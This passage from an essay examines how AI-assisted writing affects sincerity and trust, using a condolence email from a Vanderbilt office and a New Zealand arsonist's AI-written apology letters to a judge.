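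Some also claim that AI makes people avoid hard conversations. Barry cites research by Quantum Connections, a leadership advisory firm, in which the people who used AI most at work were more likely to say that difficult conversations were not worth the effort. The article gives no figures, and the firm presumably earns money by helping companies with such problems. Even if the link is real, it may exist because people who dislike confrontation use AI to avoid some of it. A survey covered in Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit ‘I don’t know’* (2026) suggests that AI also makes it harder to admit ignorance, which is another form of candor. Saying "I don't know" may seem more embarrassing when anyone can produce a fluent answer in seconds.

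### A condolence email and two letters of apology

Recipients occasionally learn that AI helped with a message that depended on sincerity. The known cases are a biased sample, because they become news only when somebody finds out and objects. But the people in these cases had something real at stake, unlike those who judged John's imaginary apology.

In February 2023, a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. The diversity office of Peabody College, part of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, emailed its students about the shooting and urged them to look after one another. A line at the end credited ChatGPT. Students told the *Vanderbilt Hustler*, their newspaper, that they were appalled. An associate dean apologised the next day and called the use of ChatGPT poor judgment, and two of the office's leaders temporarily stepped back from their roles.

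The office had disclosed the AI help itself, and without the disclosure most students would probably never have known. The reaction is an extreme version of the loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann measured. It also shows that people can expect as much effort in a message from an institution as in a note from a friend, at least when they are grieving.

In the second case, the recipient detected the use of AI. A 37-year-old woman in Christchurch, New Zealand, pleaded guilty to arson, burglary, assault and resisting police, according to LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT*. The fire caused more than $500,000 of damage to the house she rented. At her sentencing in February 2026, her lawyer said she had written apology letters to the judge and the victims.

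Christchurch District Court judge Tom Gilbert suspected that an arsonist had used AI to write her two letters expressing remorse. ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* quotes him as saying that he had asked two AI tools to "draft me a letter for a judge expressing remorse for my offending". The results convinced him that AI had generated both of her letters. Their similarity to the AI drafts is weak proof, since remorseful letters to judges tend to sound alike, but The Lawyer Mag's *Christchurch District Court judge flags arsonist’s AI-generated apology* reports that she confirmed it. Gilbert said that using the tool undermined the sentiments in the letters.

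Briefly's *Woman Uses AI to Apologize for Burning Down House, Biting Cop* reports that the woman's lawyer had asked for a 10% reduction in her sentence. The judge allowed 5%, called that "reasonably generous", and sentenced her to 27 months in prison. The other 5% would probably have taken off another month or two.

The AI help may not fully explain the judge's response. Futurism's *Show Remorse* reports that the defendant had bitten a police officer in custody and apparently "took delight" in telling the officer that she had AIDS, which would make any apology harder to believe. Defendants also have an obvious motive to fake remorse, so a judge has reason to discount even a handwritten letter. The judge still gave her some credit, so he seems to have treated the letters as weak evidence rather than punished her for using AI. We can't know how much credit he would have given a clumsy letter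 in her own words.
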